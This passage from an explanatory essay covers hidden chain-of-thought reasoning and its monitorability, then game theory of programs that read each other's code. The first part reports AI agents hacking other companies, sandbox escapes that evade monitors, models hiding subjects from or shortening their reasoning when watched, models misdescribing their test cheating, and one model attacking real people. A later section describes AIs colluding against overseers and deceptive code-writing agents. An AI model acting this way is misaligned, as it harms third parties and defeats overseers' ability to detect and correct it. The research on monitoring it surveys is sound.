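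Fixes like these have a limit because a model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue a task, and someone may always find a prompt that gets it to repeat that reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encryption can only partly hide a model's reasoning unless the model itself resists every such prompt.

### What overseers gain from the trace

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* finds that monitors that see only a model's actions and final outputs do far worse than monitors that also read its reasoning. Longer reasoning makes a model easier to monitor, whereas Wu and colleagues found that it makes leaks worse. The reason is much the same in both cases, since a reader can find more when the model writes more. To compare its own models with other companies', OpenAI needed models with complete reasoning traces, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the three it used.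 Anthropic's decision to show the model's reasoning therefore gave a competitor material for safety research.

Traces have also helped in real incidents. In 2026, AI agents did things their operators would never have approved, including hacking other companies. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) reports that the agents left a great deal of evidence in their reasoning and in activity logs, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice. In an OpenAI incident that Rein cites, a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, though the run continued for another two and a half hours.

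Asking a model afterwards what it did is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their cheating on tests and found that even when the models admitted the action, they often described it as allowed.

This source of evidence is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are declining. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are declining faster than AISI had expected in May.

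*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives the main figures from AISI's test of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

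In another AISI test, models tried to escape a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted to escape the weakest simulated sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up roughly 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

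The developers report the same trend. The Stack quotes OpenAI's description of a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces OpenAI's explanation that this measures how much evidence of a model's misbehaviour its reasoning contains. The Stack also quotes Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, who called such monitoring a core part of the company's safety strategy with "no good substitute now". The text that Luo and colleagues extracted is consistent with this trend, since Astra wrote less than the other models and often left out elementary steps.

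In 2025, Anthropic speculated that models might think differently if they knew someone was reading their reasoning, and some evidence now supports this. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned a monitor was watching. In AISI's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Hiding reasoning from the public would not prevent this, because in both cases the overseers were the ones reading it.

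### Whether the trace gives the real reasons

A long, readable trace can still leave out what decided the answer. The 11 models mentioned earlier named an influence in their prompt only about a fifth of the time unless asked to. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a similar result from another team, in which traces mentioned a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where the model had used it.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether models need the reasoning steps they write. It scored models on how necessary the steps were to the answer. A MiniMax model scored 37%, and a Qwen model with a similar number of active parameters scored 0%. Model size did not predict the score. The best predictor was whether the developer had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason.

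The study also found that models with more faithful reasoning tended to be more sycophantic, meaning they gave way more often to a user's stated opinion. This is the closest this case comes to a direct link between readable reasoning and exploitability. If an answer depends on the reasoning steps, a user who can influence the steps can influence the answer. But the sample was small, and faithful models that resisted pressure were rare but did exist, so these results don't show that a developer has to choose between faithful reasoning and resistance to pressure.

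An overseer often needs only to predict what a model will do next, and a reasoning trace can be a good predictor even when it omits causes of the model's behavior. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for calculating how likely a model is to give an unsafe answer, examined traces from two models asked for toxic text. When the model decided in its trace to refuse, a risky answer followed in 6 of 103 cases for one model and 9 of 301 for the other. When it did not, a risky answer followed in 232 of 397 cases and 101 of 199. The test used only ten prompts, with 50 traces per prompt from each model.

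A model's stated beliefs can also be a bad guide to its actions. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that recreated the situation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A monitor that believed the reasoning trace would have concluded that the model had made an honest mistake about its surroundings.

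### A full trace for overseers, a summary for the public

The way the companies now divide access to traces looks sensible. Overseers need the whole trace, most users can manage with less, and a model's reasoning can be less constrained when customers don't see it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by researchers from several organisations, described traces as a promising but possibly fragile means of oversight and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. Hiding traces from the public removes one reason for a company to tidy them up.

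Showing a summary works only if the summary is accurate, and Panfilov and colleagues found many that were not. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to derive the answer to a geometry problem step by step. In the recovered trace, the model recognised a known competition question and stated the correct answer before trying to solve it. A student who wants a worked solution might not mind, but someone deciding whether to trust the model on a new problem would be misled about what it can do. Other recovered traces, mostly from OpenAI's models, were close to unreadable, and a fluent summary would hide that too.

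When a model's reasoning is hidden, users also can't tell which of their personal details the model has copied into it, or find an instruction that someone else has planted there. Panfilov and colleagues ask companies to at least disclose when personal information enters the hidden reasoning. A company could also let users inspect the parts that concern them, which would reveal little of use to a competitor.

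The other weakness is that the company chooses the overseers. Its own staff see everything, and outside testers see what the company allows, as with access to a model's internals. The compromise would be easier to trust if an independent body held enough full traces to check a sample of the summaries. It would need strict security, since the traces contain customers' secrets as well as the company's.

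The evidence so far supports hiding traces more as a way to keep them useful to monitors than as a way to stop attackers. Hiding them slows copying and keeps harmful passages and private limits away from casual readers. But nobody has shown how well it protects against jailbreaks, and it exposed some users' secrets while the encryption was faulty. This doesn't justify hiding every model's reasoning indefinitely. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that companies might eventually release the full traces of older models, whose reasoning is worth less to competitors. Outside researchers could then check far more reasoning than any company's safety team has time to read.

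## Programs that read each other's source code before they play

Unlike a reasoning trace, which can omit what decided a model's answer, the source code of a short program is complete. Game theorists have worked out what happens when programs can read each other's code before they play. Their usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first player's points, then the second's.

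| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, so two sensible players who meet only once get 1 each when they could have had 3. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because a player who has promised still gains by breaking the promise.

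### A program that cooperates only with its copy

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), players submit programs instead of choosing moves themselves, and each program can read the other's text before it picks a move. One possible program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects if they differ.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and both earn 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ, so the opponent's program defects and the switcher earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair is an equilibrium. Someone who reads this program before writing an opponent for it learns only that defecting would lower their score by 2 points.

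Readable programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that whenever a pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium of the original game, two programs that always make those moves are an equilibrium of the game with visible code.

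These programs don't guarantee fairness either. Tennenholtz proves that a similar program can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing their moves, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. Both players could submit a program that makes the first player always cooperate and the second cooperate half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. The first player gets much less than the second but would get only 1 by changing programs.

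The copy test is also fragile. An extra space or a renamed variable makes the texts differ, so two programmers who had the same idea but typed it differently would get 1 each. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call these equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does, and so respond in the same way to any two programs that behave the same.

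Two programs that each run the other would normally never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain ends after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain always cooperates, and every earlier one copies that move. However, a program that always defects can exploit this one 5% of the time.

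### Cooperating only with proof

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that use mathematical proof to decide whether to cooperate with an opponent. It starts with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. An opponent that reads CooperateBot's code can determine that defecting is safe, and it then scores 5 points while CooperateBot scores none. A program that always defects would do equally well against CooperateBot without reading its code, but a program that reads code can exploit CooperateBot and still cooperate with opponents that would punish a defection.

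DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is harder to exploit. It searches all texts of up to k characters for a valid proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

No opponent can exploit DUPOC, even one whose author has studied its code. DUPOC cooperates only if it has found a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. The proof system is sound, which means that everything it proves is true, so DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects, and it always earns at least 1. The ticket buyer in the first section was exploitable because it acted on a credence that could be wrong, a risk DUPOC avoids by cooperating only when it has a proof.

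CUPOD does the reverse and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same reasoning, it never exploits its opponent but can be exploited. If k is 10, no useful proof fits, so CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, but if k is a billion, it finds the proof and defects.

When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, the two programs cooperate, provided k is large enough. This is hard to predict because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The proof seems to need another proof inside it, and so on without end, which no text of k characters could hold. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science students and academics what the programs would do, and around 95% guessed that they would defect.

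Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains this. Suppose a proof system can show that a statement would be true if the system could prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find that proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem a proof that both programs cooperate exists. The original theorem doesn't limit the length of proofs, but Critch had earlier proved a version that does, and it implies that the proof is short enough for the programs to find once k is large.

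The proof avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." If the agents could verify that sentence, they could also verify that they will cooperate, which would make them cooperate. The sentence is therefore true, and this reasoning verifies it. The agents can follow the same reasoning, so they cooperate.

The same argument applies to defection. If there were a short proof that two CUPODs defect against each other, both would find it and defect. By the same argument, such a proof exists, so they defect and get 1 each, although CUPOD looks like the more trusting program. Critch and colleagues think that companies or governments that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well might similarly stop once they understand each other better. They suggest that an organisation that expects to reveal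 its inner workings should first adopt a rule more like DUPOC's.

They left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, but conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, giving DUPOC 5 points and CUPOD 0. A symmetry argument supports this. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program's code into the other's. If the proof rules treat the two words alike, the same swap turns any proof that CUPOD cooperates into an equally long proof that DUPOC defects, so either both programs find the proof they are searching for or neither does. If both did, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had proved that it cooperates, which is impossible. So neither finds a proof, and each falls back on its default. However, real proof rules may not treat the two words alike. Duclaux and colleagues have now settled the match for a specific proof system, using what they call a transposition argument,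 and a computer has checked their work.

A program can therefore score lower because its code is too hard to read. DUPOC defects against any opponent whose cooperation it can't verify, so a program that would cooperate gets 0 if its code is too tangled to verify, where a clearer version would get 3. In the cases described so far, readable beliefs mostly created a risk for the agent, but an agent facing DUPOC has to be readable to get the benefit of cooperating.

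### Gaining from a visible commitment

In a zero-sum game, a player with the best possible mix of moves loses nothing by announcing it. In other games, a player can gain from an announcement if it is binding. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a small example. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader goes up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
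| Leader goes down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If they move at the same time, up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and goes left, so each gets 1.

Now suppose the leader can commit to going down and the follower can see this. The follower does better by going right, which gives the leader 2. The leader does even better by committing to go up 49% of the time and down 51%. The follower then expects 0.49 from left and 0.51 from right, so it still goes right, and the leader averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

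The follower gets about half of what it got when it could predict the leader only by guessing at its interests. So reading a policy can leave the reader worse off, and commitments that contain threats can hurt the reader far more. But the leader gains only if the follower believes the commitment. Conitzer points out that just announcing "down" would fail, because the leader would always gain 1 by playing "up" instead. Published code is more convincing than an announcement if its owner can't change it before the game.

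von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove a general result of this kind. If a leader can commit to any mixture of moves and the follower makes its best reply, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as they would be without commitment. This assumes that the leader chooses its commitment well. CooperateBot is also a visible commitment, and a terrible one. As in matching pennies, the follower must also see only the mixture and not the move it produces.

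Committing to a fixed mixture of moves doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The follower's best reply to any such mixture is to defect, so the leader can't average more than 1. Tennenholtz's program and DUPOC can get 3 because they commit to cooperating only if the other player meets a condition. An agent can make this kind of commitment only if it, too, can learn something about the other player.

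### Paying to simulate the other player

An opponent that has the code can also run it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which only one player can simulate the other, and doing so deducts from that player's payoff.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI from a company called Bobble manage the money. If the AI is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to take everything, in which case Alice loses her savings and Bobble gets $150,000. Alice can't tell whether the AI is honest, so she doesn't use it, and both earn nothing.

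Bobble then shares enough of the code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. In the new equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice runs the simulation five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking.

These odds leave each side with no reason to change. If Alice trusts blindly, she saves the $7,000 fee but has a 7% chance of losing $100,000, which costs her $7,000 on average. Bobble gets away with cheating only when Alice doesn't check, so cheating earns it $150,000 ÷ 6 = $25,000 on average, the same as honesty. Alice averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, so Bobble profits from letting a customer inspect its AI. The old outcome, in which Alice expects to be cheated and walks away, is also still an equilibrium.

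If the simulation were cheaper, Bobble would cheat less often. At a fee of $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time. Alice wouldn't check more often, because how often she checks depends on what Bobble stands to gain. An auditor may therefore still be keeping a company honest even when inspecting less often than the falling cost of inspection would allow.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player, simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided it reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. In zero-sum games, however, simulation never helps the simulated player and never hurts the simulator. This is consistent with the minimax theorem because they assume that simulation reveals the exact move, including the result of any random choice.

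Both players can also lose when one can simulate the other. Suppose two partners could start a business that would earn each of them 100, and the second would protect the profits with a four-letter password. The first partner wouldn't try to guess it, because a wrong guess means prison. But if the first partner could easily simulate how the second chooses passwords, the first could easily steal the money. The second partner would foresee this and refuse to start the business. This simulation exposes a secret that the second partner needed to keep, whereas Alice's simulation revealed only whether Bobble's AI was honest.

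### Language models as readers and writers of code

Programs used to be bad at analysing each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which ordinary programs received each other's source code. The top three ignored it and played at random.

Language models read code much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked language models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They also tested whether the models relied on helpful names in the code. In one version of each program, they hid the class names, which often describe the strategy. In another, they replaced every name with a meaningless string. The table shows how often some of the models answered correctly when they reasoned before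 answering.

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Replacing all the names lowered the stronger models' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, but the small Qwen model's by nearly 10. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Today's models are much better at programming and would probably score higher. But the test changed only the names, and a programmer who wanted to mislead a reader could also make the logic hard to follow.

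Even imperfect reading can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever its reader predicts that the opponent will, and the reader is right with probability a about cooperators and defectors alike. An opponent that cooperates earns 3a on average. One that defects earns 5 when the reader is wrong and 1 when it is right, or 5(1 − a) + a. Cooperating pays better if

$$3a > 5(1-a) + a,$$

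which means that a must be above 5/7, or about 71%. At 88% accuracy, a cooperator averages 2.64 and a defector 1.48. The agent itself gets nothing when it wrongly trusts a defector, so unlike DUPOC it can still lose individual games.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped. Each pair wrote ten successive programs. From the second program on, an agent could study its opponent's previous program. The programs played either ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour.

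The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code intended to mislead. Yet they didn't score much better than their opponents. They and the pure score-maximisers took only a moderate number of points from the cooperative agents.

A simulation of evolution, in which the more successful types became more common, gave less reassuring results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the score-maximisers drove out both of the other types. Deception could therefore persist in a population even though it gained agents little in single matches.

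Visible code may also be only part of the reason deception was limited. Over ten rounds, a program can punish a defection by defecting in the next round, without reading its opponent's code. The agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma soon settled on simple strategies of this kind, and their later programs read the opponent's code much less than their first ones did. All the agents also used the same model, and a model better at deception might have gained more.

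In Glass, players describe their strategies in ordinary English instead of code. In each round, one player can split a sum of money equally or keep all of it. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides what that player's strategy requires. The winning strategy in a tournament of nine was to share if and only if the other player would share in return. Always keeping the money came last, and always sharing came second to last. Four of the nine strategies took everything from the player who always shared.

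With the sum Glass used, receiving a share was worth about five times as much to a player as giving one cost. A player could therefore lose far more when others misread its strategy than when it misread theirs. Writing strategies in plain English also removes the copy test's problem with trivial differences, since a language model can recognise the same strategy in different words. But unlike a sound proof system, the model can misjudge a strategy.

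### Players that adjust their parameters

Neural networks learn by making small changes to their parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, give a simple version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players learn this way. Each player has one parameter, θ, and sees the other's. Player 1 cooperates with probability

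$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_1+\gamma\theta_2)}},$$

and player 2's probability follows the same formula with the parameters swapped. The number γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's parameter. If γ is 0, neither responds at all, as if the parameters were hidden.

Suppose both start with a 50% chance of cooperating. A small increase in player 1's own chance of cooperating costs it 1.5 points per unit, because it loses 2 points when the other cooperates and 1 when the other defects. The same increase in player 2's chance would be worth 3.5 points per unit to player 1. When player 1 raises its parameter, its own chance goes up, and player 2's goes up γ times as much. The change is therefore worth

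$$-1.5 + 3.5\gamma,$$

which is positive when γ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Beyond that threshold, two players that care only about their own scores learn to cooperate. Todorov and colleagues confirmed this in simulations.

However, players can learn to cooperate without that cooperation being safe. At γ = 0.7 the players drift towards full cooperation, but once there, either could gain about 1 point by a large switch towards defection. Players making small adjustments don't find this gain, but an opponent that considered larger changes could. At γ = 1.5 full cooperation is an equilibrium, so neither player can gain by switching alone.

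In most of the experiments, the researchers set how strongly each player responded to the other. When they let players learn this too, the players reliably reached cooperation only if they started out responding strongly. Players that didn't respond at first often failed to learn that responding would help. Giving networks access to each other's parameters may therefore achieve little unless the networks have already learned to use that access.

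### What neural networks lack

DUPOC's guarantee depends on proof, and nobody can prove how a large language model will behave across the situations it might encounter. Proof is difficult even for ordinary programs, and Glass considers it hopeless in practice for code that an adversary wrote. DUPOC also searches for proofs in alphabetical order, which takes exponentially longer as the proofs get longer, although Critch and colleagues note that a smarter search would give the same result.

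They also show that cooperation doesn't require certainty about what the other program will do. One version of DUPOC looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. When two copies play each other, both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, or 90% if q is 0.95. This allows for random behaviour, as in a language model, but each program still has to prove a lower bound on the probability that its opponent will cooperate.

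A language model that reads its opponent's code or stated strategy can only judge whether the opponent will cooperate, and an adversary can try to manipulate that judgement. It could keep changing its code or stated strategy until the model mistook it for a cooperator, as attackers did when they swapped synonyms in film reviews. A model's accuracy on 239 ordinary programs doesn't show how well it would resist such manipulation.

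A network's weights are also only part of an agent's policy. The same model may work for two owners with different instructions, so a copy test on the weights alone could treat an honest agent and a dishonest one as copies. The agents would have to show each other their instructions as well. DUPOC's code contains no private information, but a buyer's agent has its owner's price limit in its instructions. Showing the seller those instructions may earn trust by revealing the agent's policy, but it would also reveal the price limit and any other private facts the seller could use against the buyer.

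Kovařík and colleagues raise two further problems. The other side might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it, and an agent might notice that it is in a simulation and behave well only there. Some recent language models already write in their reasoning that evaluators are watching, so the second problem is plausible. Simulation does work on neural networks, though, because it requires only a copy to run. The program that beat KataGo learned to predict KataGo's moves in much this way.

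Networks are more likely to have partial information about each other than complete information. Two agents might have no information except that they come from the same company, or they might be able to send each other questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other.

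Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a warning. Some safety methods use one AI to check or argue against another, and they fail if the two cooperate against the people overseeing them. Each AI is then in a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting means reporting the other, and the overseer wants both to defect. Letting the AIs inspect each other would therefore work against the overseer, even though letting the overseer inspect them would help. An operator can give human auditors access to each AI's internals while preventing the AIs from inspecting each other.

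## A weak defender exposed by its own silence

DUPOC defects against any program whose cooperation it can't verify, even one with nothing to hide. If an opponent knows that an agent with favorable information would agree to be inspected, it can infer from a refusal that the agent's information is unfavorable. Mattsson and colleagues use a small game to show how much this inference can harm the agent that refuses.

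A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. The defender's AI adviser does know, and it shares the defender's aims. The AI can publish proof of the defender's condition or stay silent, but it can't lie. The attacker then chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table gives the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's.

| Attacker's choice | Payoffs if the defender is strong | Payoffs if the defender is weak |
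|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from staying away. So it makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether it is strong or weak.

Now suppose the AI is there and plans to stay silent in both cases. If the defender is strong, proof of this would keep the attacker away and raise the defender's payoff from 2 to 3, so the AI abandons the plan and publishes the proof. The attacker can work this out, so when it sees no proof, it concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The AI can't prevent this, because admitting the weakness would provoke the same attack. The defender's average payoff is now (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5.

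In each case, the AI does the best it can for the defender it serves. But a strong defender gains only 1 from having the AI and a weak one loses 12, while the attacker's average rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

The AI does this harm only because the attacker's uncertainty was protecting weak defenders. In the table, a minor attack is the attacker's best choice when the attacker thinks the chance of a strong defender is between 1/4 and 2/3. If only 20% of defenders were strong, the attacker would make a major attack even without the AI, and adding the AI would raise the defender's average from −8 to −7.4.

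### Apples in a box

Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxed apples who may label a box vaguely but may not lie. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six, buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. They can also conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number, and a law against lying achieves as much as a law requiring disclosure.

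In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything. This reasoning helps buyers avoid bad products, but in the game with the AI adviser it helps an attacker choose its victims.

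### Inspecting the AI itself

Mattsson and colleagues model an AI that knows something about a defender. They don't model an opponent that verifies the AI's own credences, and extending their result to that case takes some care.

The owner of the AI that buys betting tickets might be able to let sellers test whether it is strong, meaning calibrated, or weak, meaning its credences are badly wrong. The owner of a calibrated AI gains by allowing the test, because sellers then have less reason to look for tickets it will overpay for. Sellers can therefore treat a refusal as a sign that the AI is worth exploiting, even though they don't learn its exact credences.

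The inference from silence to weakness fails if the owner doesn't know how the AI would do on a test. An owner who has never tested the AI can't be hiding a bad result, though sellers may wonder why the owner hasn't tested it. The inference is also weak if the test is unreliable, as readings of activations and reasoning traces often are, or if sellers don't know that the owner could offer it. Refusing to let outsiders verify an AI's beliefs therefore reveals little at present. It would reveal more if interpretability improved, even about AIs whose owners never adopted the new tools.

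### Where unravelling stops

An attacker can infer less from silence when it isn't sure the defender could have provided proof. Suppose Mattsson and colleagues' AI can prove the defender's condition only 60% of the time, and the attacker can't tell when. Enough silent defenders are then strong ones without proof that the attacker's best response to silence is a minor attack. The defender averages 2.3, more than it would without the AI. At 70%, the attacker responds to silence with a major attack, and the defender's average drops to −3.95. The switch comes at two-thirds, so a small improvement in inspection near that point can greatly harm the defender.

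The outcome also depends on how much payoff a strong defender loses by providing proof. Proof is worth 1 to a strong defender if the attacker responds to silence with a minor attack, and 3 if the attacker already takes silence as a sign of weakness. If the loss is between 1 and 3, defenders might all stay silent or the strong ones might all provide proof, depending on what the attacker expects.

*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists both obstacles, along with readers too naive to be suspicious, but studies a different one. Unravelling requires that some agents gain by revealing exactly what they are. A buyer facing a take-it-or-leave-it price never gains by revealing the most it would pay, because the seller will then charge that amount.

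Such a buyer can still gain by revealing something less precise. In the earlier example of a single offer, with limits spread evenly from 0 to 100, the seller asked 50 and the buyer gained 12.5 on average. If buyers with limits below 50 can prove only that their limit is below 50, the seller asks them for 25 and everyone else for 50. The buyer's average gain rises to about 15.6 and the seller's rises from 25 to about 31.3, because buyers with limits between 25 and 50, who would have refused the single offer, now buy.

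This good result depends on how the seller interprets the proof. If the seller always assumes the highest limit consistent with what a buyer has shown, it asks for 50 from a buyer who proves a limit below 50 and 100 from one who proves nothing. The buyer then gains nothing. Ali and colleagues prove that both kinds of outcome are possible in a broad class of these games, and that some outcomes leave the disclosing party worse off than if disclosure had been impossible.

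Disclosure is also incomplete when the reader has limited time. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman presents the most favourable ones. An owner choosing which of an AI's test results to show would have the same incentive.

### What an AI can safely publish

Mattsson and colleagues also ask when public advice can help a defender without helping an attacker. In the treasure game from the first section, it can't, because the defender's gain from 1/2 to 3/4 disappears when the attacker hears the advice too.

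In another game, which has four equally likely states, partial disclosure serves the defender better than full disclosure or none. In states A and B, a defender that knows the state can win 1 whatever the attacker does. In C and D, an attacker that knows the state can hold the defender to 0. The defender averages 1/2 whether the AI reveals everything or nothing. But if the AI names the state only when it is A or B, the defender gets 1 in those states and averages 1/2 in the others, for an overall average of 3/4.

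Silence is safe in this game because it leaves the attacker unable to tell C from D, which call for opposite moves. In the game with strong and weak defenders, silence left only one possibility, that the defender was weak. But choosing what to withhold can be difficult. Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best public message is computationally hard even in a restricted class of security games.

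The AI might also publish a strategy. Their Theorem 2 concerns zero-sum games that the players can't always solve unaided. It shows that in almost all such games, an attacker who learns the defender's best mix of moves can find its own best mix by solving a set of linear equations.

The hider and chooser from the first section are a simple example. The hider's best strategy is to put one coin in his left hand two-thirds of the time and two coins in his right hand otherwise. A chooser who learns this can see that both hands are worth picking. She then needs to pick left with a probability y that makes the hider's average loss the same whichever hand he uses. He loses an average of y coins if he uses the left and 2(1 − y) if he uses the right, so y is 2/3.

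According to the theorem, if an AI gives everyone the same advice and that advice enables the defender to find its best strategy in every game, the attacker can also find its own best strategy in every game. The proof assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can solve linear equations. The advice only makes a difference if solving the game from scratch is harder than solving the equations, which is a standard conjecture in computer science. By the minimax theorem, the published strategy still guarantees the defender the value of the game. But the defender loses the chance to do better against an attacker who would have played badly without help.

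An AI could avoid this trade-off if it knew whom it was advising. Mattsson and colleagues mention vetting users and encrypting advice so that only the defender can read it. In games that aren't zero-sum, though, even private advice can hurt the defender. In one of their examples, a defender without an AI declines to make a risky guess, the attacker chooses the milder of its two moves, and the defender gets a payoff of 3. A private adviser would let the defender guess correctly every time. An attacker that knows this switches to the harsher move, even without seeing the advice, and the defender's payoff falls to 2.

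### Committing to silence

If the defender could commit its AI in advance to revealing nothing, the attacker would learn nothing from silence and would go back to a minor attack. Mattsson and colleagues point out that the defender would then get 2 again.

The commitment has to come before the defender's side knows whether it is strong. A defender that already knows it is strong would prefer to prove it, so the attacker would suspect that any defender that still wanted to commit was weak. Breaking the commitment also has to carry a large enough penalty. A penalty below 1 wouldn't stop the AI from revealing that the defender is strong, and only a penalty above 3 would rule out the bad outcome whatever the attacker expected. An owner could also leave out any means for outsiders to verify the AI's beliefs, if adding one later would be slow or difficult.

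A law can remove the temptation to disclose for everyone. Ali and colleagues mention a 2008 US law that bars health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results. Customers with good results then gain nothing by volunteering them, so insurers have no reason to suspect that those who keep quiet have bad results.

An owner can refuse to show an AI's beliefs to opponents and still show them to an auditor, as long as the auditor keeps the findings private. A public certificate for the AIs that pass would restart the unravelling, because attackers could concentrate on those without one.

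### Disclosure in return for a commitment

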